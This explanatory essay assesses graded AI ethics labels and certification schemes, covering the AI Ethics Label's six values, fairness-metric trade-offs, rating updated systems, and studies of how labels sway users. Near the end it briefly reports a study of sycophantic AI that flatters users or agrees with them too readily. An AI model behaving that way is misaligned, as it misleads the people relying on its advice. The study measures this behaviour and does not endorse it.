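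TÜV SÜD also has its own test mark for low-risk AI, for products such as automatic doors that adjust their behaviour to save energy. The tests vary by product. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* lists energy efficiency, robustness, data handling and functional safety among the factors. These are mostly technical qualities, and several are easier to measure than justice or accountability.

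The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA announced in *Vertrauenswürdige KI* in September 2026 that companies in Austria can already obtain an independent certificate through its joint venture TRUSTIFAI. It is unclear whether this certificate has grades. TÜV AUSTRIA's listed audit categories for AI certification overlap with the AI Ethics Label's values and include unjustified discrimination, accessibility and data protection.

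TÜV AUSTRIA's approach differs more clearly in what it tests. Its certificate covers the quality of the finished product as well as the development process, according to *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). For this, the developer has to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it performs well enough in them. The paper reports that documenting this in a form an auditor can certify pushed even advanced developers to their limits.

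## What does the label leave out, and do graded labels help people choose?

### Why these six values?

Later schemes kept changing the AI Ethics Label's list of values. These changes would be easier to judge if the AI Ethics Impact Group had shown how it chose the original six.

In *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024), Corrêa, Santos and colleagues accepted that the group's values are well known in AI ethics, but they could not tell where the group had found them or how it had carried out its meta-analysis. They called this a weak spot in the method. The group can cite Hagendorff's review of AI guidelines, but a review can show only which values are common, not why the group stopped at six or how it drew the boundaries between them. By contrast, the European Data Protection Board's *AI auditing proposal for algo scores* (2024), which describes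 the label as a forerunner of its own proposed score, repeats the group's claim to have reviewed 100 guidelines without questioning it.

Martin and colleagues made their own comparison of guidelines, international conventions and laws, and named the documents they used. They found accountability, transparency, well-being and some aspect of autonomy in almost every guideline. Neither well-being nor autonomy has a letter on the AI Ethics Label. For example, none of the 44 questions in the group's tables is about how easily people can reject a system's suggestions. Whether a person has the final say is a factor in the risk matrix, but a buyer would not see that on the label.

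Martin and colleagues therefore extended the VCIO model to a "VPCIO model", in which the P stands for principles. They define a value as a desirable state, such as justice, and a principle as a guide to action, such as being transparent. They gave three reasons for placing principles between values and criteria:

- Values are too vague to tell a developer what to do.
- Most AI guidelines are already lists of principles.
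- Many guidelines share the same principles, so a model built on them should be widely acceptable.

Their version has only three values: well-being, justice and understanding. It reclassifies transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability as principles, and adds criteria on preventing misuse, obtaining informed consent and supporting human decisions. To get an A on one of the new indicators, their radiation-detecting robot must give its operator all the relevant information and make choosing another option as easy as accepting its suggestion.

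The new criteria fill a gap, but the extra level may not have been necessary, since the group could have added autonomy as a seventh value and attached the same criteria to it. The distinction between values and principles is also unclear in places, and Martin and colleagues concede that justice could be either.

### What does an A show about behaviour?

Most of the answers in the group's tables record whether somebody has done something, unlike a fridge's energy class, which is based on a measurement. Anyone can check this against the tables, though the criticism doesn't come from a published source.

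It matters least for accountability, which largely consists of arrangements between people, such as who handles complaints and who pays compensation.

It matters much more for justice. Most of the best answers in that table describe reviews, documents or ways for outsiders to get involved. A developer can give the best answer to the question about simulations regardless of what the simulations find, just as with the question about working conditions.

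Of the eighteen best answers, only the one on bias in the training data sets a standard for the system's decisions. It requires the developer to ensure "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities". Demographic parity means that the system approves the same share of each group. Equality of odds means that a qualified person's chance of approval is the same in every group, and so is an unqualified person's. Equality of opportunity requires this only for qualified people.

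A useful system usually can't satisfy both demographic parity and equality of odds. Suppose a bank's software approves 80% of applicants who would repay a loan and 10% of those who wouldn't, whichever group they belong to. It therefore satisfies equality of odds. If 90% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 would repay, the approval rates are:

- group 1: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 73%
- group 2: (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 59%

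The gap of 14 percentage points is the difference between the two groups' repayment rates (0.9 − 0.7) times the difference between the approval rates for good and bad risks (0.8 − 0.1). It disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate, or if the software approves good and bad risks equally often, which would make it useless. Under the strictest minimum-requirements rule, software like this could never get an A for justice. The 2022 specification avoids the contradiction only because it sets no limit on differences between groups.

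The AI Ethics Impact Group knowingly mixed two kinds of evidence, arguing that properties of the system are easier to verify and compare, while questions about process work better where people disagree about what a value requires. This argument has some merit. RAND's *Exploring ways to regulate and build trust in artificial intelligence* lists the complexity of AI applications as an obstacle to developing and enforcing ethical criteria, and no single measure of fairness suits both a bank and a hospital. An A for justice would therefore be decent evidence that a developer had looked hard for bias and let others look too, but a buyer who wants to know how biased the system is would still need test results.

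### Can anyone rate a system before it is in use?

The group wrote that an assessor can rate a system before anyone uses it, but its own accountability table makes this difficult because some answers depend on who operates the system. The first question is whether the "operating institution" has assigned responsibilities, and another is whether it has clarified them with the manufacturer. Others concern an ombudsperson, insurance and whether staff can admit mistakes without excessive threats of punishment.

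Suppose two hospitals buy the same diagnostic software. One has an ombudsperson and good insurance, and the other has neither. The software should get a different accountability rating in each hospital, but before the sale there is no hospital to assess. The accountability grade in the supplier's catalogue would have to leave out such arrangements or assume that the customer is well run.

The group's best reply is that it deliberately included requirements for both developers and users, because AI's effects depend on the organisation as well as the software. It said an assessment could focus on either set, depending on who carries it out and when. That would work if the label showed which set the letter covers. The 2020 design has only one letter for accountability, so a buyer could mistake a rating of the supplier for a rating of the supplier and user together.

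Corrêa and colleagues raised a related objection. They feared that self-imposed requirements would weaken the method, since companies, users or governments can each decide what level to require. This criticism is fair for a voluntary label but less so for the full 2020 proposal, in which regulators would use the risk matrix to set minimum letters and the law would enforce them. No regulator has set minimum letters this way.

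### What does a single letter hide?

A single letter doesn't show why a system got a low grade. Under the strictest rule, a system could get a G for accountability because there is no ombudsperson or because nobody could pay compensation after an accident, and most victims would care far more about the lack of compensation. Publishing the answers behind each letter would solve much of this problem, though few consumers would read them.

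The group kept the six values separate, so a good grade for reliability can't hide a bad one for privacy. It left regulators, and then users, to decide which values matter more. Users could go beyond the regulator's minimums, but they could ignore its classification only if those minimums were voluntary.

The group suggested two strategies for ranking values. For example, a city might want to use people's phone locations to make its flood warnings more reliable, though this would somewhat reduce their privacy.

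The bottom-up strategy starts with the urgency of the problem. People trapped by a flood have few other options, so the city may be justified in overriding privacy this time. The group linked this reasoning to Aristotle's idea of equity, which concerns when it is right to depart from a value in a particular case.

The top-down strategy gives priority to keeping future choices open ("option values") and to people's ability to judge decisions ("legacy values"). The city should therefore delete the data after the flood, since a permanent archive of everyone's movements would be hard to undo. It should also let residents find out why the system told them to leave.

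Here the two strategies lead to a sensible compromise, but the group did not explain what to do when urgency and future options conflict.

Ranking the values also doesn't help when the conflict is within one of them. Demographic parity and equality of odds both belong to justice, so the letter would not show a buyer which one the developer had sacrificed. The model from Martin and colleagues could hide more, because it puts both privacy and non-discrimination under justice. A label based on their model would need to show the principles as well as the three values, since even the robot's D for security can end up as a B for well-being.

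### What happens when the system changes?

Developers keep updating software after they release it, and some systems continue to learn from new data. The group's tables partly allow for this by giving developers credit for repeating some checks for bias after a change, and by including an accountability question about monitoring systems that learn. But the group set no rule for when a change cancels an existing rating, so a developer who reviews updates well could still be advertising a rating given to an earlier version.

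The AI Ethics Label would need at least a version number and a date. MISSION KI already ties each result to one version.

Systems with many purposes are harder to rate because several questions in the tables presuppose a particular use. A chatbot could have one label and a different set of minimum letters for each use, but the label itself would still depend on those questions. For example, the best answer on simulations requires that they be designed for "the specific use case", and general tests of robustness count for less. Another question is whether the developer has reliably defined the groups of people affected. The maker of a chatbot that helps with both recipes and medical questions can hardly do that once for all uses. It would make more sense to rate each product built on the chatbot, but people who use the chatbot directly would then have no rating to consult.

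### Do labels change what people choose?

People also have to understand a label and use it. Researchers have tested seals, warnings and energy grades for AI, but none of the studies described here tested the six-value label. Martin and colleagues applied a modified version of the label's method to two systems, but the ratings were fictional and nobody used them to choose a product.

In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about labels that certify an AI system without grading it. They concluded that these labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively and ease worries about privacy and data protection.

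*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood these the least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, describes the evidence on labels as mixed. One possible explanation it cites is that a label raises trust only when a system seems fairly untrustworthy to begin with.

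The closest study of graded labels is by Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*. They interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed them prototype labels for two programs that recognise objects in pictures. Unlike the AI Ethics Label, each prototype had an overall letter as well as four measured properties:

| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
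|---|---|---|
| Overall letter | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63% | 81% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 59% | 68% |
| Energy per use | 0.61 joules | 1.64 joules |
| Running time | 1.29 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

The program that is wrong more than a third of the time gets the A because it is faster and uses much less energy. This is a good argument for the AI Ethics Impact Group's decision to leave out an overall grade. One interviewee asked what weights had produced the letter. The software behind the prototypes lets users set their own weights, and the interviewees liked this. But two buyers could then see different letters for the same product.

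The interviewees made more than 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions, and several wanted to use them to explain AI to customers or managers. But they disagreed about whether the labels were for experts or laypeople. One thought "robustness" meant that a program rarely makes things up, which isn't a problem these programs have. Several didn't notice that the icons were colour-coded until they saw the second label. So exact measurements had not made the label easy to understand, and justice or accountability would probably need even more explanation.

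The interviewees hardly mentioned energy use until they saw the labels, and then they began to weigh it against accuracy. Fischer and colleagues concluded that labels direct attention to whatever they display. If so, buyers may overlook anything that the ethics label's six values leave out.

The interviewees also disagreed about who should issue a label. Many wanted a central, independent authority, but nearly half worried that an authority could be biased, take bribes or be tricked. The study is limited because the participants volunteered after seeing an advertisement about AI labels, five were former colleagues of the researchers, and two of the researchers had helped develop the labelling software. It can show how people interpret a label, but not whether they make better choices with it.

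Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two language models and then use the one they picked. One model had five stars for performance and the other had three. A randomly selected 173 of them also saw an energy grade in the style of the EU label, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model.

Only 4.7% of people who didn't see the energy grades chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% of those who did. The test statistic printed in the paper is about four times too large for these numbers, but the difference is far too big to be chance. The grades had more effect on people who cared more about the environment. About 61% of those who saw the grades still chose the model with an F.

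Both models were secretly GPT-4o mini. Yet among the people who saw the energy grades, those who chose the "efficient" model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer attributed this to a placebo effect, in which people experience the quality they expect. That is plausible, but people chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The lower expectations could also have come from the three-star rating rather than the B grade. The task was short and had low stakes, and the participants already knew the European energy label.

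Labels may have less influence once people are using a system. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Participants saw either no label or one of three increasingly serious warnings. A label that only disclosed the use of AI made no detectable difference. The two warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust and willingness to return, but had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed them.

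A letter grade can affect which AI system people pick, at least in a simple experiment. That makes the evidence behind the grade more important, because a persuasive grade based on paperwork could lead buyers to the worse system. Klesel and Messer's participants also had only one letter to weigh against a row of stars. The AI Ethics Label would give them six letters, and each of two products might be better on three.
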